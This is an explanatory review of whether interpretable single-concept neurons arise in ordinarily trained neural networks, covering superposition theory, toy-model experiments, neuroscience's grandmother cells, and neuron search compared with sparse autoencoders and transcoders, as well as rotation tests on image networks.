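# Whether Interpretable Neurons Arise in Ordinary Training, and When a Simple Neuron Search Is Enough

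## Neurons, concepts and two ways of matching them

Researchers in interpretability, a field of machine learning, try to explain a trained neural network by examining the numbers inside it as well as its answers. The smallest unit they can examine is the neuron, a single number in a hidden layer that the network recomputes for every input. Many neurons vary in ways that no short description fits, but some track one thing that anybody could name. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found such neurons in Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. One is active almost only on French text, another on code in the programming language Go, and another on US patent documents.

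Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), whether or not its neurons are interpretable. This raises the question of why interpretable neurons arise at all, and how often. The answer also matters in practice, because the usual way to get interpretable units from a network is to train a second model on its activations, which takes considerable compute. If the network already contains good units, a simple search through its neurons might be enough.

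### Where the neurons are

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The neurons sit inside the MLP. In its plain form the block computes

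a = σ(Wx + b)

y = Va + c

Here x is the input vector from the residual stream, W and V are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The most common textbook choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of a are the neurons, and y is the vector the block adds back to the stream.

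A neuron with weights (1, −1) and offset −0.5 computes 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the input (2, 1), and ReLU leaves this unchanged. For (1, 2) the sum is −1.5, so ReLU sets it to zero. Each neuron also has a column in V, which determines what it adds to the output when it is active. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore treat the block as a memory in which a neuron's activation is the key, its column in V is the stored value, and y is the sum of the values, each weighted by its key.

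Many newer models use a gated MLP instead, in which two linear maps of the same input are multiplied together:

a = σ(g)·u, with g = W_gate x and u = W_up x

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several gated blocks. A gated block needs three weight matrices where the plain one needs two, so he cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The gated models still predicted held-out text better, though he offered no explanation. In his SwiGLU variant, σ(g) is close to g for large positive g and close to zero for large negative g. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families use SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

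The change matters for interpretation because a gated neuron can take large negative values when u is negative and the gate is open. When g is large and positive, a is roughly g·u, which equals ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]. A strongly positive activation therefore needs an input along the sum of the neuron's two weight rows, and a strongly negative one needs an input along the line of their difference. This means a neuron can represent two concepts without their sharing a sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count every gated neuron as two units, one per sign.

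Papers also use "neuron" more loosely, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, apply it to the 192 coordinates of the vector that leaves each of the 12 layers of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Those are closer to coordinates of the residual stream than to entries of a. σ acts on each entry of a separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with single neurons (a "privileged basis"), and the residual stream has no such step. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons used the MLP's output y as the baseline for "neurons", when a was the better candidate. In image networks, "neuron" generally means a channel, which is the grid of values one unit produces when a convolutional layer applies the same weights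 at every position of the picture. Below, an unqualified "neuron" is one entry of a.

### One meaning, several meanings, shared meanings

A concept is a property that a person can name and label in data, such as "this text is Python code" or "this patient has heart failure". Gurnee and colleagues call it a feature and require only that most humans would recognise it, though they concede that the field has no agreed definition.

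A *monosemantic* neuron responds to one concept, whether its activation is weak or strong. The Go neuron is a good candidate. Many programming languages have a "return" keyword, but this neuron is active on it only in Go code.

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The image network Inception v1 has one that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

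In a *distributed code*, it takes several neurons together to identify a concept. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in Pythia for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. They suggest that a model would hardly need a neuron for living female soccer players, because neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" already identify them in combination. Each of those three neurons could be perfectly monosemantic.

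*Superposition* is a tighter kind of packing, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer holds only two numbers and has to store three concepts. They can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. If only the first concept is present, the layer holds (1, 0). The dot product with each direction is 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only the first concept. If the first two concepts are present together, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87), and each of them gives 0.5, half its full value. The scheme works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, but the layer's first number now changes with all three.

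Gurnee and colleagues found something like this in Pythia with the phrase "social security". Three neurons in one layer respond to it, but each also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. For both "social security" and the soccer player, a classifier restricted to one neuron would do badly and a classifier with three would do well. Good performance from a handful of neurons therefore does not by itself distinguish superposition from an ordinary combination of neurons that each represent one concept.

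### The grandmother cell

Neuroscientists argued about single-concept neurons long before anyone looked for them in software. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the best-known name for the idea, the "grandmother cell", to a joke the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT. In the joke, a fictional Russian surgeon removes every cell in a patient's brain that encodes the patient's mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost all associations with his own, and the surgeon, encouraged, moves on to grandmother cells.

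Around the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed "gnostic units" for complex stimuli such as faces. Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* adds the related ideas of William James's "pontifical" cells and Horace Barlow's "cardinal" cells. Barwich warns against conflating grandmother cells with gnostic units, and complains that it was never clear whether a grandmother cell should respond to *my* grandmother or to *a* grandmother. Labeling concepts for a language model raises the same difficulty, since careless labels will not distinguish a neuron for French nouns from a neuron for French.

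Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) revived the idea with the recordings in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They studied eight patients with drug-resistant epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. The team first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, and noted which ones made at least one unit fire. In later sessions they showed three to eight different views of what each of those pictures showed. Of the 993 units they recorded (343 single cells, the rest small groups of cells that the electrode could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, these 132 units each responded to under 3% of the pictures shown.

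One unit fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and for none of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in her Catwoman costume, and even the written words "Halle Berry", which have no visual features in common with a face.

The team used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to decide which units responded to a subject rather than to some incidental feature of the image. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the subject activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen other picture, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A unit passed if its AUC was higher than those of 99 random groupings of the pictures. Fifty-one units passed, about 5% of those recorded, with a median AUC of 0.94.

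Quian Quiroga and colleagues declined to claim that one neuron stands for one person, for three reasons. Eight of the 51 units responded to more than one subject. A session lasted only about half an hour, so they could test only a small fraction of what a patient might recognise. And if a cell responded to exactly one thing, they would have been very unlikely to find it with a hundred or so pictures, yet they repeatedly found pictures that worked, which suggests that each cell also responds to things it wasn't shown. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Another review, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describes such cells as members of assemblies that represent a concept jointly. The 2005 data do support a sparse code, in which few cells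 respond to any one thing and each cell responds to few things.

### Searching the neurons or training something new

The 2005 study was itself a search: many units, many candidate stimuli, keep the pairs that respond, then test them on fresh pictures. The artificial version is easier, because a researcher can record every neuron on as many inputs as the computing budget allows. In a *neuron search* one runs labelled examples through the network, collects the activations aᵢ of each neuron i and the labels bⱼ of each concept j, and keeps the pair with the best score:

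(i*, j*) = argmax s(aᵢ, bⱼ)

The neuron search involves no training, and its only substantive part is the score s. Knauer and Rodner want s to capture both saliency, how strongly the neuron's activation is associated with the concept, and selectivity, how far that association is confined to the one concept.

The other approach adds a trained model, and it comes in several forms. The lightest is the *sparse probe*, a classifier that may use at most k neurons:

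P(concept) = sigmoid(β₀ + Σ βᵢaᵢ), with at most k of the weights βᵢ different from zero

The sigmoid converts the sum into a probability. Fitting the weights is quick, but choosing the neurons is hard because a layer of 3,072 neurons has about 4.8 billion possible sets of three. Researchers therefore mostly rank neurons one at a time and discard the weak ones. At k = 1, a sparse probe is very similar to a neuron search, except that it picks the neuron that best predicts the concept, regardless of how many other concepts that neuron would predict equally well.

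A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does without labels. It is a wide network that rebuilds a layer's activation vector x from a few active units, known as features:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of f. The penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input. The hope is that, with enough features available, superposed concepts will be represented by separate features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. After training, a person or another model must work out what each feature means.

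A *transcoder* has nearly the same form and a different target. It receives the MLP's input x and has to produce the MLP's output y, again with few features active:

ŷ = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

An SAE reconstructs a network's activations, whereas a transcoder approximates the computation of an MLP layer. The transcoder's formula is the same as a plain MLP's except for the names of the matrices, and Ye and colleagues base their argument on this similarity. An MLP's output is already a weighted sum of vectors, one per neuron, and this decomposition is exact because the MLP is the computation that the transcoder approximates. People train transcoders in the hope that a wider, sparser approximation will have more interpretable parts than the original.

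### Two questions that are easy to run together

Even if single-concept neurons exist in networks that nobody trained to have them, a simple search may not find them reliably. Knauer and Rodner address both issues, concluding that interpretable neurons "can emerge naturally" and that a simple search can sometimes uncover them. They add that none of their neurons was selective enough to be called a grandmother cell.

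A search ranks the available neurons on a given set of examples, so some neuron always comes top, whether or not any neuron is devoted to the concept. Gurnee and colleagues encountered this problem when they probed for 21 compound terms such as "prime factors". They found many single neurons that identified a term almost perfectly within the test data, but on a wider body of text the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

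Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the exercise on a larger scale with 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. The neurons chosen for these phrases had an average AUC of 0.988, but the passage that activated each neuron most contained its phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features selected in the same way. The high AUC therefore did not mean that every phrase had a dedicated neuron.

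A search can also miss an interpretable neuron, because it can only match neurons to concepts that someone has labeled. If the label is "French" but the neuron responds only to French nouns, its score will be mediocre and it may go unnoticed.

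## Why training may or may not give a concept its own neuron

A neuron is one axis in the space of a layer's activations, and researchers usually treat a concept as a direction in that space. For a neuron to represent one concept, the concept's direction has to lie along the neuron's axis. Hardly any directions in a space with thousands of dimensions lie along an axis, so this is very unlikely to happen unless something in the network or its training favours the axes.

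### What makes an axis special

Suppose for now that a layer has two coordinates and no nonlinearity. It could store concept A along the first axis, at (1, 0), and concept B along the second, at (0, 1). It could also store them rotated by 45 degrees, with A at (0.71, 0.71) and B at (−0.71, 0.71), so that each concept changes both coordinates. The next layer's weights can undo the rotation, so the two networks can give identical outputs for every input. They then have the same training loss, which gives training no reason to produce one rather than the other.

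With a ReLU on each coordinate, the two arrangements give different results. When only B is present, the aligned layer holds (0, 1), which the ReLU doesn't change. The turned layer holds (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU changes to (0, 0.71). Undoing the turn now gives 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so the next layer receives a false signal for A and only half the correct signal for B.

This is why an MLP's neurons form a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a basis as an incentive for concepts to line up with neurons, with no guarantee that they will. In the example above, the network can get around this incentive by adding an offset of 1 to both turned coordinates. B then gives (0.29, 1.71), the ReLU passes both numbers unchanged, and the next layer can subtract the 1 again. The layer is effectively linear and can be turned freely. Elhage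 and colleagues saw small networks do this when the task had no use for the nonlinearity, so the strength of the incentive depends on how much the network needs the ReLU.

Nothing should push concepts to line up with individual coordinates of the residual stream, since every layer reads from it and writes to it through linear maps. But Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. If concepts point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how often extreme values occur) of 3. The real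 vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block, treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions, but the outliers survived when Elhage, Lasenby and Olah replaced it with a version that does not. To test whether rounding errors were the cause, they trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, which would be surprising if the network relied on particular coordinates for numerical precision. The remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser usually used for transformers, which normalises the update to each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. The researchers suspected Adam but did not claim to have proved it was the cause.

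In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose updates are proportional to the gradient and therefore do not depend on the choice of axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Adam needed about one-sixteenth as many steps to reach the same loss, so few people would switch to SGD just to lower the kurtosis.

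This is good evidence about outliers, at least in one small model, but a coordinate with large values need not represent anything a person could name. Robinson and Bonner (2025) studied something a little closer to meaning in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?* They used the activations of image networks to predict one person's brain responses to photographs, and measured how much of the predictive power came from a small subset of coordinates. In some transformers, this share was much higher than after a random rotation of the activations, even though no nonlinearity acts on the layer outputs they examined. Among networks with the same architecture, those trained to match images with text, or trained without labels, had more specialised coordinates than those trained to classify images. So the coordinates of TabPFN that Knauer and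 Rodner searched could line up with concepts even without a nonlinearity.

### More concepts than neurons

A layer with N neurons has room for at most N directions at right angles to each other. If a layer of 3,072 neurons represents 30,720 concepts, most of them cannot have their own neuron, even if the nonlinearity favours that arrangement. Concepts plausibly outnumber neurons by a similar margin in language models. Elhage and colleagues point out that these models contain information about people mentioned in fewer than one in a million tokens.

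Packing in extra concepts is surprisingly cheap if the directions need only be *nearly* at right angles. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, give the classical lower bound. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two (the absolute value of their dot product) is at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

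With three directions in a plane, this gives an overlap of 0.5, as in the three-concept example of the previous section. With 30,720 directions in 3,072 dimensions, it gives only 0.017.

Small overlaps add up, however. Suppose the average squared overlap is as low as the geometry allows and the signs are mixed. If 20 other concepts are present at full strength, the typical error in reading one concept is about √20 × 0.017, or 0.08, which a network could easily filter out. If all the others are present, the error is about 3, three times the signal. Whether superposition is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how many concepts occur together.

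The counting argument rules out a separate neuron for every concept only if a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. It does not show that any given layer does so, or that training would produce such an arrangement.

### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements by building networks in which they knew every concept in advance. The input x has n entries, one per concept. Each entry is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m numbers, fewer than n, and tries to rebuild it:

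h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of concept i. Training minimises

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the concept's importance, meaning how much an error on it costs. S is the sparsity, so a high S means that concepts are rare.

Without the final ReLU, the network stores the m most important concepts at right angles and drops the rest, however rare they all are, because every overlap adds error to a linear readout. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add no error as long as only one concept is present, as in the earlier three-concept example.

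The smallest case has two concepts and a single number to represent them. With W = (1, −1), the number is 1 when only the first concept is present and −1 when only the second is. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error when each concept is independently present with probability p and has the value 1. Sharing the number fails only when both concepts are present, because they cancel to 0 and the network outputs 0 for both, so the expected error is 2p². Reserving the number for one concept and always outputting 0 for the other gives an expected error of p. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, for example, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 with reserving.

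Importance is easy to add. Let errors on the second concept count I times as much as errors on the first, with I between 0 and 1. Dropping the second concept costs Ip and sharing costs (1 + I)p², so sharing is cheaper when

p < I / (1 + I)

For equally important concepts the threshold is again one half, but with I = 0.1 it falls to about 9%. A minor concept gets space only if both concepts are rare enough that it seldom interferes with the major one.

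Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances and found sharp boundaries between three outcomes for an extra concept: the network ignores it, stores it in superposition, or gives it its own dimension. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the problem as dividing a limited number of dimensions among concepts and reports qualitatively similar boundaries in a somewhat different toy model.

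With five concepts and two dimensions, the network gives the two most important concepts one dimension each and drops the other three when concepts are common. At 80% sparsity it stores four concepts in two pairs, with the two concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners have a positive overlap of 0.31, which the ReLU does not remove. The network therefore learns a slightly negative offset b to suppress the overlap, and longer weight vectors to make up for the lost signal.

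Correlations also affect which concepts share a neuron. Networks of this kind tend to represent concepts that occur together as directions at right angles, and concepts that never occur together as opposite directions. If large models do the same, unrelated concepts should often share a neuron, which would be consistent with the neuron Bricken and colleagues found that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text.

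### From dimensions to neurons

The pentagon network shows that concepts can outnumber dimensions. It is often used to explain polysemantic neurons, but it has no neurons in the relevant sense because no nonlinearity acts on h. Replacing W with OW, where O is any rotation, leaves WᵀW unchanged, and so every output stays the same. The choice of coordinates for h is therefore arbitrary, and it makes no sense to ask whether the first one is monosemantic.

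Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second version with a ReLU on the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each neuron's weights can now be read directly from W. For each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 networks with five neurons on ten concepts of decreasing importance and kept the network with the lowest loss.

| Chance that a concept is present | What the five neurons represent |
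|---|---|
| 50% or more | One concept each |
| About 20% to 50% | Three have one concept each; two share three concepts |
| 15% | Two have one concept each; three share five concepts |
| 12% | One has one concept; four share six concepts |
| 5% to 8% | All five share eight concepts |
| 4% or less | Each concept has its own pair of neurons |

Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so in the last row all ten concepts fit and no neuron belongs to any one of them.

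This version has the weakness already described. Copying the input does not require a hidden ReLU, and the network bypasses the ReLU whenever it can. The third experiment used a task that does require it, computing the absolute value of every entry. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network without superposition needs two neurons per concept, so 40 neurons would cover 20 concepts. Elhage and colleagues gave the network 100 concepts. When each concept was present at least 30% of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At 3%, a few neurons were highly polysemantic and handled the less important concepts. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

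Between these extremes, monosemantic and polysemantic neurons existed together, and the monosemantic ones mostly represented the most important concepts. Many neurons had one large weight for a main concept and several small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main concept, and the other concepts would show up only in its weaker activations. Anyone who looks only at the neuron's top examples will therefore overestimate how monosemantic it is.

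### The same loss with different neurons

Training may not find the best arrangement of concepts across neurons, and several arrangements may be equally good. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) showed how much this matters in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They generated inputs from 512 concepts, with about eight present at a time, and compressed each input into 64 numbers using a fixed random matrix. They then trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recover the original 512 values. With twice as many neurons as concepts, no concept had to share a neuron.

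To measure sharing, they presented one concept at a time and calculated for each neuron

r = (response to its strongest concept) / (sum of its responses to all concepts)

and called the neuron monosemantic if r exceeded 0.999. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different neurons. Low rates left many neurons polysemantic. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 concepts had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that just missed the threshold.

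The monosemantic neurons had negative offsets, which makes sense because a neuron that detects one concept also picks up faint traces of the others, since all 512 share the same 64 numbers. A negative offset keeps the neuron inactive unless its input is stronger than those traces. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting training with offsets around −1. No neuron is active at that value, so training cannot start. To fix this, they made the offsets drift slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond, and removed the drift for the second half of training. This produced a highly monosemantic network at every learning rate they tried, with a comparable loss. Penalizing activations, one of the methods for designing interpretable neurons into a network, gave about the same result.

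Even these networks still had about 65 polysemantic neurons, nearly all of which responded to most concepts. Together, these neurons added a small, roughly linear correction to every output. They were not detecting particular concepts, even imperfectly, so no concept label would have described them accurately.

In the absolute-value task, the more monosemantic networks had a *lower* loss, yet some training runs still produced polysemantic neurons, even when the offsets started at −1. Training reliably produced monosemantic neurons only when the offsets drifted more slowly or the learning rate was high. So a polysemantic neuron in a trained network isn't proof that sharing was useful there, because the optimiser may have stopped at a worse solution.

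Lecomte and colleagues (2024) trace some polysemantic neurons to chance at the start of training, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Because the initial weights are random, two concepts may happen to have their strongest response on the same neuron. Training can then strengthen both connections, even though other neurons are free to represent one of the concepts. Lecomte and colleagues found that regularisation (an extra penalty during training) and noise in the neurons can each produce this effect.

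A rough calculation shows why a few spare neurons don't prevent it. If each of n concepts starts out strongest on a random one of N neurons, the expected number of pairs that begin on the same neuron is

n(n − 1) / 2N

With 512 concepts and 1,024 neurons, about 128 pairs of concepts would share a neuron. Reducing that to a single pair would take some 130,000 neurons. But these collisions need not last. Jermyn and colleagues used the same numbers of concepts and neurons, and at a high learning rate nearly every concept still ended up with its own neuron. How many collisions survive seems to depend on the details of training, so it is hard to apply either result to a large model.

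### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated concepts. Superposition is one explanation for this, and chance collisions are another. There are at least three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic in a layer that has more than enough dimensions.

The simplest is a rotated code, like the turned layer at the start of this section. Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree example to argue that superposition should be defined by the overlap between concept directions. Each neuron in the rotated layer responds to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles, so a rotation recovers them perfectly. This is a mild problem for interpretation because a suitable rotation has no more units than the layer has neurons, whereas superposition requires a larger set of units, such as an SAE's.

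A network can also store concepts in a form that no direction captures. A single neuron could have an activation of 1 for dogs, 2 for tax law and 3 for jazz. The next layer could pick out tax law by computing

ReLU(a − 1) − 2·ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

which is 1 at a = 2 and 0 at a = 1 and a = 3. This neuron is polysemantic although it holds only one number at a time and no concept overlaps with another. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such codes much, because reading one takes extra neurons and layers, whereas a single neuron can read a direction. They list it as an open question all the same.

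Finally, there may be no underlying concepts to find. Ten neurons that are each on or off can give each of 1,024 memorised inputs its own pattern, and later layers can look up the answer from that pattern. Each neuron is then on for half of the inputs, and those inputs need not have anything in common. Mathematicians use such codes to prove how much a network of a given size can memorise, but their constructions often need weights so extreme that ordinary training is unlikely to produce them.

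A neuron may also look polysemantic when it represents a single concept that the observer hasn't recognised. For example, a neuron that responds to cattle, sofas and jewellery may represent the legal concept of movable property.

### Depth, frequency and size

These explanations lead to different expectations about where clean neurons should turn up.

If superposition is the main cause of polysemantic neurons, depth matters only because concepts at some layers are rarer than at others. In an image network, early layers detect common features such as edges and later layers detect rarer ones such as floppy ears, so polysemantic neurons should become more common with depth. Elhage and colleagues report this pattern in Inception v1. The order may differ in a language model. They found the neurons of the first MLP layer extremely polysemantic, and suggest that this layer separates the meanings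 of a token, such as "die" in English and in German, each of which is rare. Both observations fit the theory, though it was partly built to explain them. If chance collisions or rotated codes were the main cause, there would be no particular reason to expect a trend with depth.

Toy models seem to give conflicting results on **frequency**. In Elhage and colleagues' models, common concepts get their own neurons and rare ones share. In Jermyn and colleagues' models, making concepts more common eventually eliminated the monosemantic neurons, and almost none were left once a typical input contained about 128 concepts. The results probably differ because the bottleneck is in a different place. Elhage and colleagues feed every concept separately into a layer with too few neurons, so sharing adds more error when concepts are frequent. Jermyn and colleagues give the layer plenty of neurons but compress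 its input to 64 numbers, so the neurons can no longer separate the concepts when too many occur at once. An MLP in a transformer may face both problems, since it reads from a residual stream that is usually narrower than its own hidden layer. A single concept that is common and important should still have the best chance of a dedicated neuron. But if collisions are the main cause of sharing, a concept's frequency should have little effect on whether it starts out sharing a neuron.

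The effect of **model size** depends on whether the number of concepts stays fixed. If it does, a wider layer should help under either explanation, because superposition becomes unnecessary once there are enough neurons, and doubling the neurons halves the expected number of collisions. In Jermyn and colleagues' experiments, wider layers had more monosemantic neurons, but the share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at about one neuron per concept. A larger language model also learns rarer concepts, however. If its concepts grow in proportion to its neurons, the expected share of neurons with a collision stays about the same, and superposition may never go away. Elhage and colleagues leave open whether scale alone would remove superposition, because that depends on how quickly concepts become less important and less frequent along the long tail, which nobody had measured for a real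 model.

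## Single-concept neurons found in ordinary image and language networks

Toy models can produce monosemantic neurons, polysemantic neurons or a mixture, depending on conditions that nobody can determine for a full-size network. Researchers therefore have to examine real networks to learn what ordinary training produces. They began with image networks, and an influential early result was that single neurons are no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons.

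### Random directions that look meaningful

In the early 2010s, the usual way to interpret a unit was to find the images that activated it most and see what they had in common. This assumes that units are better to look at than other directions in the layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested that assumption. If φ(x) is a layer's activation vector for image x, and eᵢ is the axis of unit i, the usual method picks the images with the largest

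φ(x) · eᵢ

Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ, the direction of a single unit, with a random direction v and picked the images whose activations φ(x) gave the largest φ(x) · v. They did this in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In the digit network, one unit's top images shared a rounded lower stroke, and one random direction's top images shared a loop at the lower left. The random directions looked as meaningful as the units, so they concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole.

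If that were right, there would be little reason to search through neurons, but the evidence was a few rows of pictures judged by eye, with no score or count. Top images are also a weak test because a trained network tends to give similar images similar activation vectors, so the images furthest along almost any direction will probably resemble each other.

### Scoring every unit against labelled pixels

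In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured what units respond to instead of judging it by eye. They combined several image collections labelled with a total of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so they can be compared with *where* in a picture a unit is active.

The units are channels of a convolutional layer. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across the dataset. They then enlarged its grid of activations to the size of the picture and marked the region M where the unit was above its threshold. Finally, they compared M with the region L that carries a concept's label, adding up over all the images:

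IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If M covers 1,000 pixels and L covers 3,000, with 500 in common, the IoU is 500/3,500, or 0.14. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten dog detectors count once.

A threshold of 0.04 is fairly lenient, because if M and L are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels. But it is well above chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025. Passing the threshold therefore indicates a real association, though the unit may also respond to many other things. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

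They also asked people to judge the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Some raters described what the image patches that most strongly activated a unit had in common, and others checked the descriptions. By this standard, 57 of the 96 units in the first layer (59%) and 194 of the 256 in the fifth and last convolutional layer (76%) were interpretable. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, reports that 36 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer represented colours and 19 represented textures, while 114 of the 194 in the last convolutional layer represented objects.

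These shares probably overestimate monosemanticity, because the raters saw only the top patches, where a unit's main concept dominates. The raters also found the automatic labels less convincing than the human ones. In the last layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable units and 91% of the labels people had written.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) counted detectors in VGG-16, a larger network trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Each unit gets only one label, so at least 93 units (18%) must have passed the threshold. The method differed slightly from the 2017 version in that a second network labelled the pixels and a unit's active region was defined by its top 1% of activations.

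One of these units detects airplanes. The training labels included airfields, hangars and runways, but no airplanes, and pictures of those scenes do not always contain one. The unit's IoU for airplanes was only 0.09, but Bau and colleagues also tested it on photographs from ImageNet, a separate collection labelled by object. A simple threshold on the unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (chance is 50%).

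Scene labels may still have helped, since particular objects matter for telling scenes apart. Bau and colleagues therefore examined a network trained on unlabelled photographs to generate pictures of kitchens. One of its middle layers had 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects, so such units can arise without human labels.

### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues also directly tested the claim about random directions in their 2017 work. They multiplied the activation vectors from the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet by a random rotation Q. Each new coordinate mixes all 256 units, but no information is lost, since the next layer can undo the rotation.

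After the full rotation, the layer's coordinates matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units did. If most directions in the layer corresponded to some concept, the number would have stayed about the same. The number of detectors declined steadily as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a network trained on scenes and ten times on one trained on objects. Both networks lost many detectors, and the scene network lost more because it had more to begin with.

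They also tested whether the rotation made the activations harder to learn from. They froze AlexNet's lower layers and retrained its upper layers from scratch, reaching 51.9% accuracy with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. A network can therefore do its task about equally well with far fewer interpretable units, so interpretability isn't simply a side effect of good performance.

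The rotation test shows that Szegedy and colleagues were wrong about this layer, at least when measured by agreement with labelled concepts. It also suggests why their pictures were misleading. Zhou and colleagues found rotated directions, including one for heads, whose top images looked very consistent but whose IoU across the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for the same concept. The top images alone don't show this difference.

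The test does not show that units are the best directions, because a random mixture of 256 units is a weak baseline. A method that chooses its directions carefully, such as an SAE, could still find better ones. The rotated layer also had about a fifth as many detectors as the original, so we should expect a few matches even on arbitrary axes.

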